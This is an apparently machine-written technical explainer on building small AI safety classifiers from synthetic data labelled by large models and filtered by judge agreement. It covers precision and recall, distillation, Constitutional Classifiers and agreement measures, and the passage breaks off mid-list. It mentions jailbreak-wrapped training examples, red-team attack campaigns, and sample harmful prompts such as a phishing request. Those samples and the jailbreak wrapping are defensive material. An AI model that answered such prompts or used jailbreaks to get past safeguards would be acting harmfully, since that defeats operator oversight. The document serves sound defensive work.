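# Training small safety classifiers on synthetic data labelled by a large model and filtered by agreement

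## The task and the terms

A safety classifier, also called a guard model, is a model that reads a message going into or coming out of an AI system and predicts whether it breaks a safety policy. The policy is a written description of what the operator does not allow, such as instructions for making weapons or encouragement of self-harm. Most current guard models are language models, usually much smaller than the chatbots they screen. Training one requires thousands of example messages, each labelled harmful or harmless.

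People can write those labels, but this is slow and expensive. Instead, a large model, called the teacher, can write the messages and label them. The builder keeps the examples whose labels look reliable and trains the small classifier, called the student, on them. A common sign of reliability is agreement between several judgements of the same message, made by different models or by one model asked repeatedly. How well the method works depends on how reliably agreement indicates a correct label, and on how much data the builder discards to get that agreement.

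### Where the classifier sits, and why builders want a small one

A guard can run before or after the main model, as a diagram in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* shows. An input guard checks the user's prompt, and blocking a prompt at this stage avoids running the main model. An output guard checks the response, which can be harmful even when the prompt is harmless. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is a safe prompt, and an assistant that advises stealing one from a zoo, which counts as criminal planning.

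An answer can also become harmful partway through. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into instructions for making the pesticide after several paragraphs. The paper's guard therefore scores every token (a word or piece of a word) as the main model produces it, so the application can stop the answer midway.

Whichever side it stands on, the guard runs on every message, and most messages are harmless. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, put the extra computation for Anthropic's input and output classifiers at 23.7%. Delay matters as much as cost. The target in *Persona Guardrail* (2026), an account of a guard in production use, is under 100 milliseconds for nine calls in ten, and the system meets it with a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds. It does so partly by producing a single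 token, allow or block, and partly by using a model that activates only a few billion of its parameters at a time. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

Some operators have no graphics processor to run a guard on, or cannot send their users' messages elsewhere. Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) built small classifiers for these operators in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. They note that open guards with 1 to 9 billion parameters take seconds per request on an ordinary processor. On a six-core desktop machine, their 66-million-parameter student took a median of 24 milliseconds, and a student with half a billion parameters took 128. They did not time the large teacher on the same machine, so the size of the speed difference depends on other people's measurements,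 though nobody seems to dispute that the students are faster.

### Counting the errors

A classifier can miss a harmful message or flag a harmless one, and the standard measures count these two mistakes in different ways. The counts below come from da Cruz Filho and colleagues, who tested their half-billion-parameter student model on 6,361 prompts that its teacher had never labelled.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
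|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 4,078 | 1,683 | 5,761 |
| Harmless prompts | 23 | 577 | 600 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 4,078 out of 4,101, or 99.4%. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags, here 4,078 out of 5,761, or 70.8%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 82.7%. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two inputs, so near-perfect precision doesn't make up for mediocre recall. The benign false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the classifier flags, here 23 out of 600, or 3.8%.

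The 8-billion-parameter teacher had a recall of 73.6% and a benign false-positive rate of 4.8% on the same prompts. A student one-sixteenth the size had recall about three points lower. Its false-positive rate was also slightly lower, but the confidence intervals for the two rates overlap, so that difference may be due to chance.

Precision and F1 both depend on the share of test messages that are harmful, which was nine in ten in this test. Real traffic is more like ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, roughly 7% of which are toxic according to Artificial Analysis. If the student missed harmful messages and flagged harmless ones at the same rates on 10,000 messages of that kind, it would catch about 495 of the 700 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 356 of the 9,300 harmless ones. Precision would drop to 58% and F1 to 64%, even though the classifier was the same. These estimates are probably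 too low, because the test's 600 harmless prompts lean towards ones that merely look dangerous. Still, a builder who reads only the F1 from a mostly harmful test set will overestimate how well the classifier will perform in production. The benign false-positive rate does not depend on the mix, which is a good reason to report it separately.

All these counts also depend on the decision threshold. A classifier normally gives each message a score, and the operator chooses the score above which a message is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also blocks more innocent users. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues fixed it at 0.5 throughout.

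### Distillation, and two kinds of label

Knowledge distillation means training a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and credited Rich Caruana and collaborators with an earlier version of the idea. The most accurate system was often a very large network, or an average over many networks, and was too slow and expensive to serve to large numbers of users. Hinton and his coauthors therefore ran the large system on a set of inputs, recorded its answers, and trained a small network to match them.

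The large model's labels can be hard or soft. A hard label is a single class, harmful or harmless, and a soft label is a probability, such as 0.7 for harmful. In an early test on images of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues found that a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained on hard labels made 146. The smaller network made 74 errors when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels.

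"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" attributes the gain from soft labels to the information in the probabilities of the wrong answers. An image of a BMW has only a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times greater than its chance of being mistaken for a carrot, and a small network can learn from the ratio. A safety classifier with two classes gets less of this information because there is only one wrong answer. If harmful has a probability of 0.7, harmless must have 0.3. The probability still shows how close a message is to the boundary between the classes. Labels of 0.55 and 0.99 both round to "harmful", so rounding removes the difference between a borderline message and a blatant one.

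The difference shows up in the quantity that training reduces, the cross-entropy loss. Write q for the label and p for the student's probability that the message is harmful:

loss = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

For a given q, the loss is lowest when p equals q. A hard label of 1 therefore pushes the student's p towards 1 even when the message is ambiguous, while a soft label of 0.67 pushes it towards 0.67.

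Large models often give probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that their soft labels are almost the same as hard labels. Hinton and colleagues addressed this by dividing the model's raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. If the raw score for "harmful" is 4 higher than the score for "harmless", the probability of "harmful" is 98% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 4. They also found that it helped to train on the correct labels alongside the soft ones, at a lower weight. Synthetic messages come with only the teacher's labels, so a builder has to use agreement as a substitute for correct labels.

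### From Llama Guard to the small guards of 2026

Current guard models follow the pattern of Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023. Inan and colleagues chose the smallest of the three Llama 2 models, with 7 billion parameters, mainly to keep running costs down. They trained it to answer "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, to list the categories violated. The probability of that first word serves as the score. Meta's red team, specialists who attack models to find their weaknesses, labelled all 13,997 prompts and responses without a teacher model.

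Soon afterwards, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and restricted topics. With the classifiers, their system refused over 95% of held-out attempts to trick it into giving harmful answers, compared with 14% without them. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points.

Shieldstral is a fair example of the state of small safety classifiers in the summer of 2026. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, dated August 4, announced a 3-billion-parameter model with freely downloadable weights that runs on a single 16-gigabyte graphics card. The operator writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence. The model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" are converted into a probability, with a threshold of 0.5. The technical report, *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi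 and colleagues, 2026), gives an average F1 of 84.9% on text benchmarks. That equals the figure for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which has 20 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before it answers.

Calvi and colleagues' training set has about 54.1 million samples. They used a language model to relabel the public datasets, then removed the samples on which its label differed from the original. They call this agreement filter cross-validation. Their ablations, experiments that change one ingredient at a time, isolate the effect of adding some 4.4 million synthetic samples, but not the effect of the filter. Adding the synthetic samples raised F1 from 61.1% to 84.4% on a test of closely related harm categories. The same language models wrote that test and the synthetic training data, so some of the gain may come from the classifier having learned their style. On Aegis 2.0, an outside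 dataset, F1 fell from 88.5% to 87.1%.

Several newer guards are smaller still. In October, *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) introduced a 1.7-billion-parameter model for settings like live chat, where a model that writes out its answer can take seconds per check. It is one of a growing number of "decision models", which score preset answers instead of writing text. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) announced another the same month. In November, *Exstill* (2026) reported tests of two guards, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, in six languages.

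HaloGuard 2.0, also from November, has 0.8 billion parameters. Lenin and colleagues trained its English version on 584,575 responses, about 1% of Shieldstral's total, and report an average F1 of 83.6% on six benchmarks of English responses. Shieldstral's average covers a different set of tests, so the two figures can't be used to rank the models. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 had learned to judge the prompt and largely ignore the response. Given pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it classified both correctly only 13.9% of the time. A further 106,043 responses, written to target such failures, accounted for much of the rise in average F1 from 72.8% to 83.6%.

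Nearly all of these numbers come from the organisations that built the models. In *BELLS-O*, an independent comparison of 28 systems, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia object that existing benchmarks are often biased towards vendors and leave out cost and delay.

### The procedure, and one message on its way through

The builder first uses the policy to write instructions for a generator, a model that produces candidate messages. The instructions request some harmful messages and some harmless ones, and the label requested for each candidate is its target label. A panel of judges, models that compare a message with the policy, then labels each candidate. The builder turns the judges' labels into an agreement score, discards every candidate that scores below a chosen agreement threshold, and trains the student on the rest. Finally, the builder tests the student on a gold set, messages that are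 kept out of training and labelled by somebody other than the teacher, normally people. If the teacher labelled the test as well, the result would measure only how closely the student copies the teacher, as da Cruz Filho and colleagues point out.

For example, a request for a worried parent's question, with the target label "harmless", might produce the candidate "How many paracetamol tablets are dangerous for a small child?" Two judges label it harmless, and a third labels it harmful, perhaps because it asks for a dangerous dose. The agreement score is the share of judges that chose the most common label, which here is two-thirds. With an agreement threshold of 0.6, the message is added to the training data as harmless, but with a threshold of 1, which requires consensus, it is discarded.

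Keeping the paracetamol question affects two figures for the whole batch. The retention rate is the share of candidates that pass the filter, so keeping the question raises it. Purity is the share of kept examples whose label is correct, so the question raises purity if "harmless" is the right reading of the policy and lowers it otherwise. The builder can find the retention rate by counting, but calculating purity requires the right answers, so in practice the builder has to estimate it from a sample that people have checked.

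In a small example, a builder orders 10,000 candidates, half of them meant to be harmful. Three judges label every candidate, and each judge is right 85% of the time on both harmful and harmless messages. Using one judge and no filter would give a retention rate of 100% and a purity of 85%, leaving 1,500 wrong labels in the training data. With three judges and two possible labels, at least two judges always agree, so the agreement score is either two-thirds or 1. A threshold of two-thirds or lower keeps all 10,000 candidates with the majority's label, and a higher threshold keeps only those on which all three judges agree. How much the higher threshold improves purity depends on whether the judges make mistakes on the same messages, which can't be worked out from the 85% figure. If all three made exactly the same mistakes, they would agree on all 10,000 candidates, and the filter would keep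 the same 1,500 wrong labels.

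## Writing the policy and generating the examples

A policy used to generate training data needs to describe both what the operator forbids and what it allows. The generator also writes the harmless examples, and without a description of allowed content, most of them will look nothing like the harmful ones. A student trained on such data learns to flag topics and words. Some builders therefore write policies that cover both allowed and forbidden content. The best-known example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025.

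### From a constitution to training data

Sharma and colleagues call their list of permitted and restricted topics a constitution. The constitution they published is for chemical weapons. Its harmful side covers acquiring, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading the controls. Its harmless side includes everyday chemistry, such as how soap is made, and requests that have nothing to do with chemistry, both ordinary ones, such as for a workout plan, and harmful ones, such as for help making counterfeit money.

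The list of harmless content includes counterfeit money because this classifier has to detect only chemical weapons, so "harmless" just means that a message doesn't break this particular policy. A judge model that applies a general standard of harm would label such examples wrongly, and several judges might well make the same mistake. Some of the harmless entries also use words from the harmful list. For example, "release systems" refers to a weapon on the harmful list and to a computer program on the harmless one.

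To turn the constitution into data, a language model first writes queries that cover the categories. It then writes harmful and harmless outputs for each query, and another model removes accidental refusals. Builders use less restricted models for this step because ordinary chatbots often refuse to write harmful text.

The next step is augmentation, which changes the wording of each example but keeps its meaning, and therefore its label. Models translate the examples, paraphrase them, wrap them in known jailbreaks (tricks for getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training), or combine these changes. Sharma and colleagues also add harmless messages from outside contractors to reduce false positives.

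Attackers spent more than 3,000 hours on the first system of this kind, with up to $15,000 on offer, and nobody found a single technique that drew detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the system was unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. It had a much larger harmless constitution, more training data, more augmentation and recalibrated thresholds.

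An ablation suggests that the harmless constitution mattered a lot. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers without the synthetic data from it, keeping only the fixed pool of harmless messages. Adding the data back improved robustness to attacks by over 40%. Harmless examples help a classifier catch attacks by lowering the scores it gives to innocent messages. If it gives high scores to innocent chemistry questions, the operator has to raise the decision threshold to limit false alarms, and more attacks score below it.

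Even with harmless examples in the training data, the classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and 26% of those in GPQA, whose questions are at graduate level. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so telling advanced chemistry from weapons chemistry seems to require a capable model as well as the right data, and very small students may struggle with it.

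In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described the next generation in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They generated the training data the same way, with a constitution that also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and mainly changed the classifiers. The new system evaluates each response together with its prompt. A check on the main model's internal activity, which takes very little compute, selects which conversations go to a larger classifier. Over a month of production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries and used about one-fortieth of the compute needed to run one classifier on everything. Attackers made roughly 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability, but no technique that worked on all the test questions.

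Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the earlier paper's 0.38%. This overstates the improvement, because their own figure for the previous generation on production traffic is 0.073%. The data recipe hardly changed, so a builder can learn little from the gains about how to write examples. Cunningham and colleagues do suggest targeted synthetic data, aimed at teaching the intended boundary, for future work.

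### Listing the look-alikes of each harm

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), published in July by the company Astroware, puts much more of the boundary into the constitution. The constitution has 46 policies, divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, it lists the legitimate uses that a guard could most easily mistake for it and the words they share. For arson, the legitimate uses include fire investigation, forensic science and lighting a campfire, and the shared words include "accelerant" and "ignition point".

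The generator uses these lists to write examples in pairs. One message is harmful, and its twin keeps the topic and much of the vocabulary but has a legitimate purpose, such as journalism or law enforcement. Pairing discourages the classifier from judging messages by single words. If a word occurs in h harmful and b harmless training examples, a classifier that looks only at that word can at best estimate the probability of harm as h/(h + b). When the word occurs only in harmful examples, this probability is 1, and the classifier can label every training example containing the word correctly without learning anything else. When every harmful example containing the word has a harmless twin that also contains it, the probability is one half, so the classifier has to learn from other features.

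An agreement filter can upset this balance. Suppose 1,000 pairs share a word, and the judges agree on 900 of the harmful messages but only 600 of the harmless twins, because the twins are harder to judge. After filtering, 900 of the 1,500 remaining messages (60%) are harmful, so the word is again associated with harm. A builder who filters paired data should check the balance afterwards, or drop both members of a pair when either fails the filter.

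Training on pairs could also introduce a new shortcut. If the harmless message in each pair always comes from a journalist or a researcher, the student may learn to label messages harmless whenever the sender claims to be one. Astroware's pipeline counters this by using the same framings, including role play and claims of authority, for both harmful and harmless messages.

Of the roughly 1.26 million examples in the corpus, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a boundary, and 17% are ordinary harmless messages. The harmless examples close to a boundary help prevent the guard from flagging questions that only resemble dangerous ones, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. A guard may also flag a recipe because of odd formatting or an aggressive tone, and the ordinary messages help prevent that.

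The smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.9% on seven English benchmarks and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts. The best of the other open guards in the comparison, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 87.0%. How much the look-alikes contributed is hard to tell, because the models differ in many other ways. Astroware's generator also imitated the style of real prompts, many of them from the training sets of ToxicChat, Aegis and WildGuard, whose test sets are among the seven benchmarks. The model's largest leads were on ToxicChat and WildGuard.

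### One rule and four candidates

Suppose that a policy contains the following rule. The assistant must not help anyone get into another person's accounts or devices without permission, but it may explain in general terms how such intrusions work, and it may help people protect themselves. A generator might write these four candidates from it:

| Candidate | Target label | Distance from the boundary |
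|---|---|---|
| "Write a text that looks like it's from my coworker's bank so she'll send me her password." | Harmful | Far |
| "What's an easy way to remember a long password?" | Harmless | Far |
| "My girlfriend wouldn't mind. How do I read the messages on her phone without her noticing?" | Harmful | Near |
| "I think my ex is spying on me. How do people read the messages on someone's phone without them noticing?" | Harmless | Near |

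The girlfriend question and the ex question share most of their words, so neither topic nor vocabulary separates them. The first speaker claims to have permission but wants secrecy, which someone with permission wouldn't need, while the second wants protection. Nearly any judge would label the other two candidates correctly. A student model needs some easy examples like these, but thousands more would teach it little.

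Careful people might still disagree about the ex question, since a detailed answer would help a spy as well as a victim. The rule also doesn't cover a daughter who wants the photographs on her late father's phone, because the owner can no longer give permission. If the generator writes that message, neither label is right until somebody amends the policy.

### When the text doesn't match its target label

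A model asked for a harmful message may not produce one. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) advises treating every label that comes with a generated example as weak until someone has cleaned the data.

The most obvious failure is a refusal. Sharma and colleagues found that even less restricted models occasionally refuse or wander off topic. When Astroware had models translate its examples into other languages, it typically lost 5% to 20% of the harmful ones in each language to refusals. At a 10% refusal rate, 500 of the 5,000 candidates meant to be harmful in the batch of 10,000 would be refusals. If they stayed in the data labelled "harmful", the student would learn to flag polite refusals.

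Searching for English phrases like "I can't help with that" catches only some refusals, as Astroware discovered when one in Swahili got through. Its pipeline now uses an embedding model to compare the meaning of each candidate with 16 standard refusals, and drops any candidate with a similarity above 0.72. Real refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and genuine content scored between 0.40 and 0.61.

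Softening is harder to catch. Instead of the fake text from the coworker's bank, a generator may write "How can I tell whether a text from my bank is genuine?" This is a good training example, but its target label is wrong. Astroware uses a second model to check that each translated harmful message keeps the intent of the original. In a trial with Amharic, however, the checker was less reliable than the translator. It rejected 29 of 30 translations, although manual review and the refusal filter found them accurate. Astroware then switched the check off for Amharic and several other African languages.

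Harmless examples near the boundary tend to go wrong in the opposite direction, by breaking the rule. For example, the generator may turn the question about the ex into a request for step-by-step instructions. Sharma and colleagues ran into this problem when they had a model invent new attacks along with harmless counterparts. The counterparts were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the training data noisier, and the later system did not use this source.

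So errors in target labels are systematic. They also sit close to the boundary, where the student most needs correct labels.

Errors like these may explain the worst weakness of *HaloGuard 1.0*. The 0.8-billion-parameter model flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indian languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 16% to 23% in the other language groups tested. The paper partly attributes this to a shortage of harmful examples in those languages. But it also reports an even smaller harmful share for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%, against 28.7% for the Indian languages), where the model did far better. Softened translations that kept the label "harmful" would produce the same pattern by teaching the model to flag mild messages. This is only a guess, but a builder could test it by asking native speakers to check a sample of the translations.

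### Variety and realism

A generator that receives the same instruction a thousand times tends to return the same few messages with small changes, so builders usually vary the instruction. Subcategories vary the content, and Astroware's constitution also varies the form. For its arson example, it lists three ways of asking (a direct request, a role play or a hypothetical), three levels of detail and three formats, which makes 27 combinations. The builder can count the examples for each combination and generate more where there are too few. *BARRED* (2026) also splits the subject into dimensions to make the examples more varied. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) instead varies the generator, using 74 open models that each produce pairs of risky and harmless messages in similar wording.

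Even varied synthetic prompts are often more grammatical and more explicit than what people type. Astroware's pipeline therefore gives the generator a real prompt whose length and tone it should copy. It also specifies a length shorter than the target length, because the models tend to exceed the specified length.

*Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) uses a second model to identify the features that distinguish synthetic text from real text. The researchers, from JPMorgan Chase, wanted guards for two financial applications, a search engine and a customer-service chatbot. One model writes harmful messages, starting from real harmless queries and a description of the rule. A second model receives one real message and one synthetic message, picks out the synthetic one and explains its choice. A third model collects the explanations and rewrites the first model's instructions so that its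 messages avoid those features. The cycle repeats until it reaches a set limit or further changes stop helping.

Lakara and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter student on the results and tested it on real messages that people had labelled. For comparison, they trained the same student on messages from a single pass of the generator. They report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless messages. The full cycle raised macro F1 from 0.86 to 0.92 for prompt injection (attempts to override the application's instructions) and from 0.45 to 0.66 for off-topic questions.

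The off-topic result is less impressive than it looks. The test had 154 acceptable questions and 46 off-topic ones, so a classifier that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 77% and a macro F1 of about 0.44. The single-pass student was barely better than that, and the student from the full cycle had an accuracy of 76%. The full-cycle student learned to recognise some off-topic questions, but wrongly flagged about as many acceptable ones.

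Realism mattered more than usual here because every real training example was harmless and every synthetic one was harmful, so a student could have done perfectly in training just by recognising synthetic text. The second model had the reverse problem. When Lakara and colleagues allowed its instructions to change too, the task drifted from identifying the real message to identifying the safe one, since both had the same answer, and they had to keep the instructions fixed. Including synthetic messages under both labels would remove the underlying problem.

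### Fixing the label before the text exists

In all these methods, a model interprets "harmful" and "harmless" as it writes. Ordinary code can instead choose the facts of each example and work out the label from them. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) does this for a different task, routing court communications within a public legal office.

The code first draws a random specification, which includes the type of legal act, the deadline and whether the court has granted an injunction. Fixed rules then determine the labels. For example, a deadline in hours gives an urgency of level 4. Finally, the code produces the text using prewritten openings, closings and phrases that express the chosen facts.

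The same approach could work for the rule about accounts and devices. The specification would have three fields: whose device it is, whether the owner has given permission, and whether the user wants instructions, a general explanation or protection. The code would label an example "harmful" if the device belongs to somebody else, the owner has not given permission and the user wants instructions. If the policy changed, the builder could change the code and relabel every example at once.

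This guarantees that the label follows from the specification, but the text may not express that specification. For example, "My girlfriend wouldn't mind" is meant to convey that there is no permission, but some readers will think there is. Antunes and colleagues guard against such mismatches by training a classifier on one set of templates and checking that it recognises the type of act in the others. They rewrite any template that reads as a different act. They also check for shortcuts by testing that a simple classifier, given only surface features such as length or the presence of a phrase, predicts the label no better than chance.

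Neither check can show that the rule itself is right. Antunes and colleagues warn that a bad rule "will be applied faithfully and wrongly", and they admit their checks "cannot certify realism". The evidence for the method is modest so far. A model trained largely on such data found the right office for 37.6% of communications on invented organisation charts it had never seen, compared with 15.2% for simple word matching. The approach probably suits policies that depend on a few definite facts. When harm depends on tone or implication, as with the girlfriend's phone, a builder still needs a judge that reads the finished text.

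## Getting labels and scores from the teacher

A target label records what the builder requested, but the finished message may not match it, so the teacher has to read each message and label it against the policy. The teacher can also give a score that seems to show how reliable its label is. Builders get these scores in several ways, and the same message can score high on one measure and low on another.

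### Choosing the teacher

A larger or better-known model isn't always the better judge of a particular policy. *PAM* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues, 2025) compared three large open models with human raters on four policies. Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, came closest to the raters on a rule against medical advice, but had the largest average error of the three on whether content suited children under 13.

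A builder can find this out only by running the candidates on a gold set for the specific policy. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), which distils a judge of answer correctness, ran such a check and found that the teacher's labels matched human ones on 97.5% of 3,212 samples. Smaller gold sets give less precise estimates. If a judge gets 85 of 100 gold messages right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 77% to 91%, so 100 messages are enough to reject a bad candidate but not to rank two good ones.

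Accuracy is also hard to interpret when people disagree, as they often do about safety. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) reports about 74% agreement between annotators on NVIDIA's safety dataset. A judge that matches 75% of human labels on such data may be as good as another annotator.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask directly whether a model can stand in for an annotator. Their Alt-Test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 examples. The tester sets one annotator aside and counts, for each message, how many of the others chose the judge's label and how many chose the absent annotator's label. Call ρ_judge the share of messages on which the judge matches at least as many of the others as the absent annotator does, and ρ_human the share on which the annotator matches at least as many as the judge. Ties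 count towards both. The judge beats this annotator if a significance test supports

ρ_judge > ρ_human − ε

where ε is an allowance for the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The tester repeats this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

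Suppose the judge and one annotator tie on 80 of 100 messages, the judge does better on 8 and the annotator does better on 12. Then ρ_judge is 0.88 and ρ_human is 0.92. With the allowance for experts, the judge clearly beats this annotator. With the allowance for crowd workers, the result isn't significant (p ≈ 0.09). So a judge that is slightly worse than the people it replaces can pass, and the choice of the allowance ε can decide whether it does.

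With no worked examples in the prompt, nearly all of the six models tested passed on four of the ten datasets, and none passed on two. On ratings of emotional support for queer teenagers, the small GPT-4o-mini and the larger GPT-4o each beat three of four experts. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat none.

Newer models are just as uneven. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed the requirement that the same annotators label every example. The test repeatedly draws a sample of examples with three human labels each, replaces one of them with the judge's label, and measures how much the panel's agreement changes. The judge passes if the test can rule out an increase of more than 10% in disagreement. The test often needs only about 100 examples. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 35% of the combinations with a standard prompt, and in 47% when each used its best prompt.

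One of the datasets, DICES-350, contains chatbot conversations that people rated for safety. Agreement among the annotators was only 0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the standard prompt, replacing one annotator with Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered agreement to 0.14, while using the much smaller Gemma 3 12B raised it to 0.22. Both models passed with their best prompts, as did two GPT-5.6 models. When Omar and colleagues required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups, Gemma still passed, but the other three models failed among Latinx annotators.

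Neither test can detect mistakes that the judge shares with the annotators. Both also compare the judge with a typical annotator, so if the annotators are careless, a pass is weak evidence that the judge is good. In that case, the builder needs to improve the gold set first.

### Five measures of agreement

The simplest score compares the judge's label, y, with the target label, t:

agreement = 1 if y = t, otherwise 0

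This takes only one call per message, because the generator's instructions already provide a second label to compare against. *PADMÉ* (2026), which builds test data for models that evaluate AI agents, passed examples through judge filters and raised the match between synthetic labels and the human majority from 73.3% to 84.6%. About 15% of the surviving labels still differed from the majority.

Other scores start from n labels for the same message, h of which are "harmful", and take the share of the more common label:

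agreement = max(h, n − h) / n

The n labels can come from one judge run n times on the same prompt, one judge run on n wordings of the prompt, or n different models. The score is calculated the same way in each case but measures something different.

Repeated runs measure the randomness in one judge's answers. If the judge replies with a single word at a temperature of 1, each run is a draw from the probabilities it gives to "harmful" and "harmless", so reading those probabilities directly takes less compute and is more exact. Repeats are more informative when the judge writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning can differ between runs. At a temperature near 0, almost every run gives the same label, so the agreement score approaches 1 even for a confusing message.

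Rewording the prompt tests whether the label depends on how the builder phrased the question. Using a panel of different models also tests whether the label depends on how one model was trained, although models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

A panel's agreement score depends heavily on the formula. When two of three judges agree, the majority share is 0.67. The share of agreeing pairs is 0.33, because only one of the three pairs matches, and a measure that counts only full consensus gives 0. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports that three judges all agreed on roughly 22% of about 280,000 responses, while each pair of them agreed on between 36% and 53%. An agreement threshold is therefore hard to interpret unless the builder also states the formula.

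Researchers often correct agreement for chance with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much judges agree beyond what chance would produce. Two judges that each flag a random 5% of messages will agree on 90.5% of them, but their kappa will be 0. Kappa is calculated over a whole batch, so you can't use it to decide whether to keep a single message. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) reports that a panel of seven safety judges had a kappa of 0.232 on all its training data and 0.805 on a high-confidence subset, and presents the rise as a sign that the filter works. But selecting messages on which judges agree raises kappa almost automatically, whether or not the labels are right.

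The last source is a label that already exists, e, usually from a person:

agreement = 1 if y = e, otherwise 0

Mistral's cross-validation filter for Shieldstral uses this score. But a mismatch may only mean that the old label followed a different policy. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, had GPT-5 Mini relabel a dataset of personal information using stricter definitions. In five categories, 59% to 86% of all positive labels appeared only in the original data. One original label marked a passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", although the sentence doesn't mention a passport.

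Hsu and Berlin replaced the old labels instead of dropping the disputed examples. They then had two other models check 50 disagreements from each category, and the models agreed with the new labels in 68% and 72% of cases. The rest included real mistakes, such as failing to recognise the format of a Swiss social security number.

### Two scores that look like agreement

Many judges can report the probability they give to their label. If z₁ and z₀ are the judge's raw scores for "harmful" and "harmless", the probability of "harmful" is

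p = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₀))

The probability p measures how likely one model is to output one word rather than the other after one prompt, so it doesn't include a second judgement. A model that misapplies the policy can give a wrong label a probability of 0.99, and a filter on p will keep it.

A rubric grade measures something else again. A judge with a five-point rubric might give 1 to a severe violation, 3 to a moderate one and 5 to full compliance. A grade of 3 describes the message, and the judge may be quite sure of it. With J judges who give grades g₁ to g_J, the panel's average is

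average grade = (g₁ + … + g_J) / J

The average of several grades doesn't measure how closely they agree. On a scale of 1 to 5, grades of 3, 3 and 3 have the same average as grades of 1, 3 and 5. An agreement score has to use the spread of the grades, for example 1 − (highest − lowest) / 4, which is 1 for the first set and 0 for the second.

The question "How many paracetamol tablets are dangerous for a small child?" shows how far the scores can diverge. Its target label was "harmless", and two of the three judges agreed with that label. The other results in this table are invented, but none is unusual.

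| Measure | Result for the paracetamol question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Target label against judge A | Both "harmless" | 1.00 |
| Judge A, ten runs | Nine "harmless", one "harmful" | 0.90 |
| Judge A, five wordings | Three "harmless", two "harmful" | 0.60 |
| Three different models | Two "harmless", one "harmful" | 0.67 |
| Judge A against an existing label | An older dataset has it as "harmful" | 0.00 |
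| Judge A's probability for its label | 92% on "harmless" | 0.92 |
| Judge A's rubric grade | Minor concern | 4 out of 5 |

With an agreement threshold of 0.8, the question would enter the training data under the first two measures and stay out under the next three. The probability of 0.92 is close to the result of the ten runs, as expected if the judge answers in one word.

### PAM: averaging the grades of a panel

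PAM, short for Policy-Aligned Moderation, uses a panel without an agreement threshold. Fatehkia and colleagues describe seven stages:

1. The builder divides the policy into separate rules. The paper uses 17, from general safety to respect for vegan diets.
2. A model writes instructions for generating user questions, about 17 sets per rule. Some mention the rule, while others approach it indirectly, for example by requesting party dishes when the rule concerns allergens.
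3. Nine models write the questions. Four of them are "uncensored" models that rarely refuse.
4. Another model checks the questions and fills in placeholders such as "[religion]". It revised about 2% of them.
5. Ordinary models write responses that follow the rule, and the uncensored models write responses meant to break it.
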